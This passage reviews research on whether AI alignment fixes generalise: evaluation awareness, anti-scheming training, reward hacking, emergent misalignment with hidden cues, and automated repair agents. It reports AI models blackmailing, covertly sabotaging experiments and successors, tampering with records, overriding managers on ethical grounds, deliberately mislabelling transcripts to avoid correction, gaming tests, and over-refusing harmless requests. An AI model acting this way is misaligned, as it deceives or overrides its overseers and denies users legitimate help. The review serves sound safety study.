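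Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment with 100 scenarios very similar to those used in training. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then suppressed internal signals that they associated with artificial or fictional situations. The model misbehaved in 0–5% of the scenarios for most signals, and in up to 8–9% for some. Suppressing ten randomly chosen signals caused no misbehaviour. Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

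So on scenarios like those in training, most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 may have depended on the model suspecting a test. The result was better on the research sabotage test, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in none. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's suspicion raised its rate to only a few percent. In a third test, about financial crimes, suppression caused no misconduct. On the original blackmail scenario, it raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from 0% to about 7%, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

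Anthropic concludes that suspicion explains part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. The experiment has weaknesses, since altering a model's internal signals may also damage its reasoning. It is also uncertain whether the scenario training caused the suspicion. Anthropic expects a connection because it had expanded its training on behaviours broadly similar to those in the tests, but it says it lacks a complete explanation.

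Counting only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test only partly solves the problem. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks: if a model voices suspicion in 20% of runs, how far can anyone trust the other 80%? In one of Anthropic's examples, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when researchers suppressed a test-related signal.

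Kutasov and colleagues still favour direct training for narrow faults, but it is hard to know which faults are narrow. Blackmail over an affair looks very specific, and the researchers had to investigate before concluding that it was part of a much broader failure.

### OpenAI's attempt with documents

OpenAI got a much weaker result from a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes the company's preliminary experiments on a model the size of its o4-mini. *Midtraining* is an extra stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers used documents that Tice and colleagues had published, in which fictional AIs face a choice between good and bad conduct. They trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents in which the AI chose well, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents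 in which it chose badly. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

The effect faded as the tests became less like the training documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional dilemmas, the model trained on the well-behaved documents scored best and the one trained on the badly behaved documents scored worst, as expected. On most of the chat tests, these two models scored about the same. On tests with agents, the average scores of all three models did not differ significantly. One set of agent tests came from earlier research on anti-scheming training, and the other gave the model coding problems that it could pass only by cheating.

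The blackmail test was an exception, because the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about badly behaved ones. This agrees with Anthropic's result. But on this test and one other, models trained on either kind of document behaved substantially better than a model that skipped this training stage. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI alignment a more prominent subject for the model, regardless of what the fictional AIs chose.

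In Anthropic's first story experiment, Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on stories about good AIs with one that skipped this training. A comparison with a model trained on stories about bad AIs would show how much of the improvement came from the good examples and how much came from training on stories about AI at all.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. They used similar amounts of text, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the different results. But Anthropic's documents describe a particular character and its principles at length, while OpenAI's describe choices by assorted fictional AIs. The later training also differed. Anthropic showed that the effect survives reinforcement learning that itself teaches harmlessness, while OpenAI then trained its model only on skills. Neither study shows whether the effect of Anthropic's documents would survive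 a long period of training only on skills. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods stop a model from cheating on tasks whose rewards encourage it, which is roughly what OpenAI's coding problems measured.

Together, the studies are good evidence against assuming that text about well-behaved AIs will improve behaviour everywhere. The laboratories used different documents, models, later training and tests, so the studies can't show which difference was decisive. A first step would be to train one model on both sets of documents and run both sets of tests. OpenAI says future work should check whether such documents improve models' behaviour or only their ability to recognise tests. The same check would be valuable for Anthropic's advice dataset.

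### New failures in summer 2026

The blackmail test is now of little use for evaluating newer Claude models, because Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the whole group of tests that includes it. Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for other ways agents misbehave by writing new fictional scenarios, running them on models from six companies and reading the transcripts. Anthropic had applied its newer methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onward, so for those models the new scenarios were partly an adaptive test of the fix.

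Researchers found four kinds of failure. The first appeared in a test where an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and has to decide whether to let it run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, in one case replacing the key data with zeros and reporting success. Five Claude models made no secret changes in 100 runs, but in 39 of those runs they blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team.

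The second failure was helping a company founder hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13 of 20, and the five Claude models in 14 of 100 combined. In some runs GPT-5.5 went to the other extreme and warned the investors from the founder's own laptop.

The other two failures involved models acting on ethical objections. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 came to believe that its company had published a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. Claude then gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a question for a chat channel shared with researchers at other companies, though it repeatedly told her that she didn't have to act.

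The last failure was mislabelling. The researchers asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions in 18 transcripts where Claude had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when the prompt said that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, compared with 3% when it said the opposite label would have that effect. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the errors sharply, but some Claude models still mislabelled transcripts when given an explicit option to decline.

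Models from other companies mislabelled much less often. But the comparison is unfair to Claude, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, subjects that Claude models treat as important. They also warn that they found every scenario by deliberately searching for failures, often in particular models, and that 20 runs are too few to rank models.

These results don't show that the fix for blackmail failed. A model that no longer threatens people to save itself may still override them for what it considers good reasons, and it isn't obvious how a dataset designed against self-interest would prevent that. Training a model to reason about ethics might even make it more likely to override people for such reasons. Nobody has tested this. Doing so would require running the mislabelling test on models that differ only in whether they were trained on the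 advice data.

Mislabelling also complicates the evidence for every repair in this group, because developers use language models to grade audits. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run an audit and label the result under the same conditions, it mislabelled the result in all ten runs. Redwood Research makes a related criticism of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. If training leaves a model misaligned, the assessment of it is probably less reliable too.

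Lynch and colleagues want to turn their scenarios into fixed, shared tests that don't favour any developer's models. These would allow the direct comparison that Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies lack, provided that developers don't train on them. Anthropic, for example, trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling those in its own tests.

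## Training against covert behaviour, and repairs that hold only in some contexts

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to stop models from *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Current models don't do this in a sustained way, so the researchers measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. To keep the tests well apart from the training tasks, they had different researchers build each.

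If a model stops scheming after training, it may have become honest or it may have learned to hide its scheming better, and its behaviour looks the same either way. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) therefore requires any such fix to hold in situations far from the training, when the model doesn't think anyone is testing it, and when the model already has a bad goal.

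### Teaching the principles

The researchers started from the released versions of o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that reason before they answer. They trained both with *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to recall written principles and apply them as it reasons. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives a short version of the principles. The most important one forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply.

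Marius Hobbhahn, one of the researchers, explains the training steps in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The models first attempted the training tasks with the principles in their instructions. The researchers kept only the attempts in which a model behaved honestly and reasoned about the principles. They then deleted the principles from the instructions and fine-tuned the models on the remaining text, so that the models would learn to recall the principles unprompted. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on similar tasks and rewarded only the models' actions. Rewarding the reasoning as well might have taught the models to write whatever scored well.

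All the core training tasks involved one kind of covert action, secretly breaking a rule. Each task had a rule that made it impossible to complete honestly, so the right response was to refuse and tell someone. For example, the library assistant might be asked to list a reading group's overdue books without opening any member's records. A model could get full marks on these tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical ones that it could complete honestly.

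### Results far from the training tasks

The 26 evaluations contained more than 180 test environments and covered sabotage, cheating, lying about facts and deliberately underperforming on tests. The table shows how often the models acted covertly and how often they wrote in their reasoning that someone was testing them.

| Model | Covert actions, before → after | Cut | Mentions of a test, before → after |
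|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% → 0.4% | 97% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 97% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Hobbhahn recalls that covert actions on the training tasks fell to zero or almost zero. That implies a fix transfer of about 0.97, slightly better than the 0.94 of Peng and colleagues' guard classifier, and on tests much less like the training data.

The researchers counted an action as covert only if a person had read the model's reasoning and found a clear intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the rates, which would leave the proportional reduction about the same. But the strict count misses deception when the model doesn't write down its intention, and o3's reasoning was often hard to follow. One passage was about as long as *Macbeth*, and o3 used words like "vantage" and "overshadow" in unexplained ways.

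The improvement was much smaller in more ordinary conversations. OpenAI's separate test based on realistic ChatGPT use includes cases such as falsely claiming to have improved a user's code. Deception on this test fell by 55%, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

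Some of the remaining covert actions were serious. In some runs the model never mentioned the principles, and in others it cited the rule against lying and then lied. In a few, it invented a principle or reversed a real one, reasoning that the first principle required it to lie. Hobbhahn thinks this resembles motivated reasoning, in which a model looks for an excuse that lets it finish its task, though the researchers did not study this in detail.

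The fix mostly held after further training. The researchers trained the repaired o4-mini further in skills such as coding, using more than 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training had used. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, far below the original 8.7%. The share of runs in which the model cited the principles fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and it sometimes prioritised finishing the task over them.

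### When the model suspects a test

A model could also do well on all 26 evaluations by learning to be honest whenever it suspects a test. The researchers edited o3's reasoning to check whether suspicion affects behaviour. When they removed remarks about being tested and let o3 continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they added such remarks to reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Suspicion therefore made o3 behave better, and the anti-scheming training had made both models mention this suspicion more often.

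However, stated suspicion of being tested can't explain most of o3's improvement. The repaired model mentioned a test in 4.5% of runs. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those runs, its rate would have been 4.9%, well below the original 13%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, against an original 8.7%, so suspicion could explain a larger share of its improvement.

This calculation leaves out suspicion that a model doesn't put into words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found internal signals in all of them that distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of suspicion, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which answers would show it. The two sets of prompts also differ in style, so the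 signal doesn't prove that a model believes it is being tested.

Evidence about how test awareness affects behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which knowledge about tests may have made models safer even when they never mentioned a test. In another study it cites, adding or removing remarks about tests barely changed the answers of open reasoning models, so the effect found in o3 may not be general. A model can also recognise an alignment test but misjudge what it rewards. In OpenAI's example, the model concludes that it should follow every instruction, although the test is meant to check whether it refuses dangerous ones.

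Mentions of being tested also increase without any safety training. During experimental OpenAI training aimed only at capabilities, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Hobbhahn reports a rate of 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even on the strictest measure, and says he can no longer trust the model's results. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator later declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

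### When the model already has a bad goal

To see whether the fix would work on a model that was already misaligned, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, "GPT-5". The model never had access to the real GPT-5. In the test environments, it took computing resources from the successor or proposed excessive requirements to block the successor's release. It also became much more likely to act covertly in situations unrelated to this goal.

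The normal anti-scheming training then made the model less likely to attempt sabotage. When it still did, it usually did so openly. In some runs it announced the sabotage, carried it out and then emailed people about it. This is an improvement, since the people in charge could step in, but it suggests that the training suppressed the secrecy more completely than the goal. The model also still sabotaged GPT-5 covertly in some cases.

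The model in this experiment had not been trained to resist the repair. A model that understood the purpose of the training might behave well until the training ended, and this experiment can't show whether the repair would work on such a model. Apollo Research considers the method insufficient for future models.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

In November 2025 Anthropic and Redwood Research described a repair that worked in one setting and failed in another. They were studying *reward hacking*, in which a model gets its reward by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. They told a pretrained model about such loopholes and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used in production. When the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When the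 researchers asked it to work on the code for their own study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting its own misalignment.

When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. Anthropic tried to repair it with safety training based on ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well in chat but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a similar gap in chat-based training led to Claude's blackmail.

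*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the three effective remedies reported in the abstract of Anthropic's study. Developers can close the loopholes so that the model never learns to cheat, use a wider variety of situations in safety training, or use *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With this prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but it no longer seems to treat cheating as a sign that it is the kind of AI that harms people. Inoculation prompting cut the wider misalignment by 75–90%. Strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

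Deleting the examples of cheating from the training data did not help, apparently because the remaining examples still contained enough traces of it. thezvi also quotes Oliver Habryka's objection that developers can't simply tell a model that cheating is fine once it cheats on crucial work. Inoculation limits how far the damage spreads, but someone still has to close the loopholes.

Outside attempts to repeat the inoculation result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced it by training Meta's Llama 70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. They mention another group that found no measurable benefit.

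Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the model the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate, so a developer who only asked what it believed would have thought the repair had worked. But after the model learned to cheat, its misalignment score was 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

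### Misconduct that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that standard tests miss. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on bad examples, such as code with undisclosed security flaws, and applied three common repairs: mixing harmless examples in with the bad ones, training on harmless conversations afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable during training, as inoculation prompting does.

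Each model was asked eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. The questions were then asked again with a cue that resembled the training data.

| Repair | Model | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code diluted to 20% of the data | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Answer as a piece of Python text |
| Insecure code diluted to 20% of the data | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | Answer as a piece of Python text |
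| 10,000 harmless conversations after insecure code | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% | Answer as a piece of Python text |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% | The request is for a class |

Diluting the insecure code with other training data hid the problem surprisingly well. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave under 0.4% misaligned answers without the cue. With the cue, the misconduct returned and extended beyond code to harmful advice and support for extreme views. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip.

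Training on harmless conversations afterwards did much better. The rate with the cue was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it but far below the 25% that GPT-4o reached with the same cue when 90% of its data was insecure code. The ten thousand harmless examples therefore probably removed most of the hidden misconduct as well.

Inoculation produced the least predictable cues. One dataset included 90 answers in a distinctive format that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, a model trained on it said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then added an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With the instruction removed after training, seven of ten models said they were Hitler at most 1% of the time, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when it was put back. Even the opposite instruction, never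 to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back. Results varied greatly between training runs, and with a differently worded inoculation, only instructions very close to it brought the persona back.

This is consistent with Anthropic's success with inoculation, because Anthropic tested its models without the training instruction. Its models also learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both make the instruction less likely to trigger misalignment. In an experiment where GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, the training instruction triggered misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training examples and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including reasoning in the examples for a DeepSeek model lowered its rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The researchers did not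 test full reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much hidden misconduct remains in Anthropic's released models.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes the same problem in a variant of inoculation that ties the bad behaviour to an invented word. In one test, all three cues raised misalignment after the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, although none had any effect before.

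### Changing the context as well as the request

Dubiński and colleagues exposed these failures by keeping the question almost the same and changing its setting. More questions of the usual kind would not have exposed them, even if a developer had asked the model trained on fish recipes a thousand more about money or boredom.

A tester could do this with the library assistant by asking for a neighbour's loans in an ordinary chat, then as one step in a long task with access to the database, then as an entry in a table. The tester should repeat the request with any instruction the developers used during the repair, and with the opposite instruction. The tester should also give the same prompts to a model without the suspect training, in case the cue alone causes bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues ran such a check on models trained on secure code, and these models gave almost no misaligned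 answers with or without the classroom cue.

Developers are better placed than outsiders to choose the settings because they can search their own training data for cues. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester without that knowledge is unlikely to guess the right cues, and trying every possible cue may not be practical. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to narrow the search. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the inoculation instruction. This similarity of internal state predicted the strongest cues better than similarity of wording did. The method requires access to the model's internal signals and the original instruction.

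The model's suspicion that it is being tested is the hardest part of the setting to change, because any scenario a tester invents may look like a test. OpenAI's test based on realistic conversations partly avoids this problem, and it showed a much smaller improvement than the invented scenarios did.

Developers can also vary the context in training, as Anthropic did when it widened its safety training. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes agents trained on tasks that reward cheating but have an honest solution, with limits on the agents' behaviour that depend on the situation. Their training carried over to new tasks and wordings, and the agents adjusted when they had permission to do more. A program could check every violation in those tasks, which is rarely possible when an agent is writing emails or advising a person.

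## Automated researchers repairing ten measured failures

The repairs described so far are hard to compare because different teams made them, each using its own models and tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied one procedure to ten failures. AI agents devised the repairs, and the researchers then tested each one on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

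The failures were deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, reward hacking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty. For each, the researchers chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights that had plenty of room to improve.

### How the agents worked

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Another model checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents were told which benchmarks to improve but never saw the test questions, and they could build on each other's results.

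The best method against deception targeted a failure in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The model would answer a factual question correctly, then contradict itself if the user offered a tip for a different answer or put a false claim in the prompt. The agent collected the model's answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. This alone might have taught the model to contradict anything a user added, so the agent included pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the added claim was true. The model had to correct the false claim and accept the true one. Wu had used contrasting examples in a similar way to repair KataGo.

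In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the type of training mattered more than the examples. Agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap to a perfect score, even when they could write whatever data they liked. This rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% when they could use any method. Each figure comes from a single run, and the experiment did not test whether the differences carried over to unseen tests.

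### How the score works

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the repair closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If the score is the share of tests passed, this equals the percentage drop in failures. A model that goes from 60% to 80% closes half the gap, and its failures fall by half, from 40% to 20%.

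The agents tried to maximise the *geometric mean* of these shares over three to five benchmarks. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares. The table shows the geometric mean for two invented repairs of the hypothetical library assistant, tested on three ways of extracting a neighbour's loan record.

| Benchmark | Untrained score | Repair A: score (share closed) | Repair B: score (share closed) |
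|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.40 | 0.70 (50%) | 0.94 (90%) |
| Translation | 0.50 | 0.75 (50%) | 0.95 (90%) |
| False identity | 0.60 | 0.80 (50%) | 0.604 (1%) |
| Ordinary average | – | 50% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | – | 50% | 20% |

Repair B has the better ordinary average but barely improves the benchmark on users who claim to be someone else, which lowers its geometric mean to 20%. If repair B had not improved that benchmark at all, its overall score would have been zero. An agent therefore can't get a good score by fixing the easy benchmarks and neglecting a hard one.

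### Results on the hidden benchmarks and in audits

The agents closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap on the benchmarks they were optimising. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best score among roughly 150 methods, and some of these best scores will be partly luck. A few agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers found among 1,601 methods. But the 82% result for deception was not a fluke of one run, since Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs.

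The hidden benchmark gives better evidence of transfer. Its prompt injection test placed the attack in tasks where the model uses tools, and its jailbreak test used an unfamiliar family of attacks and a different grading method. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the repairs had made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of this result would be about one in a thousand.

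That is still a low bar, because a repair that closed only 1% of the gap would pass. Chen and colleagues show the hidden scores in a chart without giving the numbers, so readers can't calculate the exact fix transfer. They also chose hidden tests that share a mechanism with the benchmarks the agents optimised. For deception, they tested models that lie under pressure and left out models that lie because someone tells them to, since a fix for one need not help with the other. The test therefore covers new settings for a known problem and provides little evidence about related problems with a different cause.

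The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and questions another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the audits and graded the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The repaired models did better than the unrepaired ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The researchers had used the hidden benchmark, but not the audit, to choose among the leading methods for this test.

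The table gives results for two of the ten failures, in three-turn conversations, and two more from a later experiment in which agents optimised the audit score directly.

| Failure | Model | What the agents optimised | Audit score, before → after | Gap closed on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | Benchmarks | 8.7 → 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | Benchmarks | 7.5 → 5.7 | 28% |
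| Sexual content | GLM-4-32B | The audit | 5.86 → 3.25 | 54% |
| Misinformation | GLM-4-32B | The audit | 7.02 → 6.16 | 14% |

The repairs for prompt injection and deception did about equally well on their benchmarks, closing 79% and 82% of the gap. In the audits, all of the improvement carried over for prompt injection but only about a third for deception. This comparison is rough because the audits used grades from 1 to 10, while the benchmarks measured failure rates. Even so, a developer who saw only the benchmark scores would have had no reason to trust the deception repair less than the prompt injection repair.

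Beyond some point, better benchmark scores also stopped bringing clearly better audit scores. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for these two failures by benchmark score and audited four from each ranking. The deception method near the middle scored 5.4 in the audit, where lower is better, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the top-ranked one 2.1. The lowest-ranked deception method scored 8.1, worse than no training, although it had slightly improved the model's benchmark score. The benchmarks may produce only so much general improvement, or such small models may be unable to absorb more. Chen and colleagues say that four methods per failure are too few to tell.

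They also applied the selected training methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement on the hidden benchmark held. So a training recipe found on a small model can work on a larger one, although the largest model tested had only about 14 billion weights.

### Repairs optimised on a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the agents needed several benchmarks. One team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on a third.

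The researchers conclude that the method had learned something specific to its own benchmark. But their chart shows that the method also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, a fourth benchmark that the agents had not seen. This matters because the main results used InjecAgent as the hidden benchmark for prompt injection. A developer who held out only InjecAgent for testing would have concluded that the repair generalised very well, even though it had failed on two of the three unseen benchmarks.

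The jailbreak version of the experiment was much larger. Three teams of eight agents worked with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and each team optimised for a different benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods, and the researchers trained and scored 453 of them. In the HarmBench team, the typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on that benchmark. The equivalent figure was 24.2% for the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% for the StrongREJECT team.

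Almost none of this carried over when the researchers tested each team's winner on three unseen refusal benchmarks. For every winner, one score rose and two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, the agents in the main experiment had optimised against several sets of jailbreaks together, and their method improved the model's score on StrongREJECT, which was hidden from them.

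Optimising for a single benchmark also rewarded over-refusal. On HarmBench, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when it was required to answer at least 58%. Chen and colleagues recommend optimising for as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which single benchmark would produce a general fix.

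### Side effects and larger models

The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. The winning methods for all ten failures lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The reward-hacking repair, which had the highest safety score, lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

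Anthropic's summary overstates these results by saying the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. A version of the paper with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, claims only that the methods largely preserved capabilities.

In the later experiment, twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The best accepted version of the 32-billion model scored 21.6% on a combined measure of the gap closed. Another version scored 48.0% and was safer on nine of the ten behaviours, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for this model.

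Agents can also improve the audit scores of leading models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This shows that the method can work at this scale, but it is weaker evidence of transfer than an independent test would be, because the agents had optimised for the same kind of audit that measured their success.

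Nobody searched at length for new failures in the repaired models. The audits of the small models lasted at most five turns, and the auditor, unlike the attackers in Go, did not train against a particular repair. For jailbreaks, the auditor sent only one disguised request. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a test that OpenAI's anti-scheming repair had mostly passed.

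### Starting from one reported failure

Agents of this kind need several benchmarks to optimise, and a newly discovered failure usually has none. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour, which is closer to what a developer has when a failure is first reported.

A3 first guesses why the example made the model fail. It then proposes related kinds of request, each with at most two changes from an earlier kind. For each kind, it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless counterparts. It measures how often the model fails on the harmful requests and how often it refuses the harmless ones, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Peng and colleagues' jailbreak proliferation also generates variants from one example, but without this feedback. A3 sets aside some of the most unusual kinds of request for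 testing and trains the model on the others. A second agent adjusts the training settings and the mixture of harmful, harmless and ordinary examples over repeated runs.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks. After the sycophancy repair, Qwen-2.5-7B failed on 5.3% of the requests that A3 had set aside, but its failure rate on an outside sycophancy benchmark fell only from 68% to 42%. The tests differ in questions and grading, but the gap is a reason to distrust a held-out test written by the same agent that wrote the training data. The repair still improved the outside result, whereas training on a published sycophancy dataset made the model worse on an outside benchmark. The political repair raised the score on an outside neutrality test from 45.7% to 70.4%, and neither repair noticeably reduced general ability.

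The method worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, which easily lost general skills during the repair. When Llama was trained on a random mixture of the generated examples with the settings that suited Qwen, its score on a knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by making 85% of the training data ordinary examples, but Llama's sycophancy rate then fell by only just over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety examples to a model's main post-training data instead of retraining the finished model.

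## What decides whether a fix carries over

The ten cases disagree widely about how much protection a fix gives against variants.

| Case | What developers observed | Level of fix | Kind of test | Result on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patches | Flaws that attackers exploited | Often instance | Real attacks | At least 6% of the flaws exploited in 2021 came back as variants by mid-2022 |
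| Image classifiers | One type of distortion (L2) | Technique | Types fixed in advance, each attack optimised | 43% of the gap to specialist models closed, against 86% on the seen type |
| Go program | One ring attack | Technique | Adaptive | Retrained attacker's wins cut by 16%, against 100% for the original |
| Violence filter | Passages that fooled it | Technique | Adaptive, by the same contractors | Time to find a failure doubled to 26 minutes |
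| Public chatbots | Shared role-play prompts | Near instance | Held-out misspellings | Success cut by 42%, against 85% for the original wording |
| Filter trained on single examples | Six jailbreak families | Technique | Held-out | Success cut by 93.6%, against 99.6% for seen families |
| Filter trained on written rules | Known styles of jailbreak | Whole subjects | Synthetic attacks, then adaptive | Success cut by 95%, but four people got all the answers in a week-long challenge |
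| Blackmail by agents | Threats in a test scenario | Disposition | Fixed tests | Misconduct cut from 22% to about 3% by similar scenarios with reasons, and to about 1% by advice to users facing dilemmas |
| Covert behaviour | Secret rule-breaking | Disposition | Held-out, by separate researchers | Covert actions cut by 97%, deception in realistic chats by 55% |
| Ten failures repaired by AI agents | Poor benchmark scores | Varied | Held-out | All ten improved, by unstated amounts |

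The last column mixes several units, so it can't be used to rank the fixes. Even where the units match, the reductions vary widely, from 16% for the Go program to 97% for covert actions. This might be due to differences in the training examples, whether the training taught reasons, how closely the variants resembled the observed failures, or the tests themselves.

### Varied training examples

Two teams changed the variety of the training material, and both found a large effect. When Peng and colleagues replaced copies of each jailbreak with generated variants, successful attacks fell about ninefold. Chen and colleagues found that repairs agents optimised on several benchmarks also improved results on a hidden one, while jailbreak repairs optimised on a single benchmark brought almost no average improvement elsewhere.

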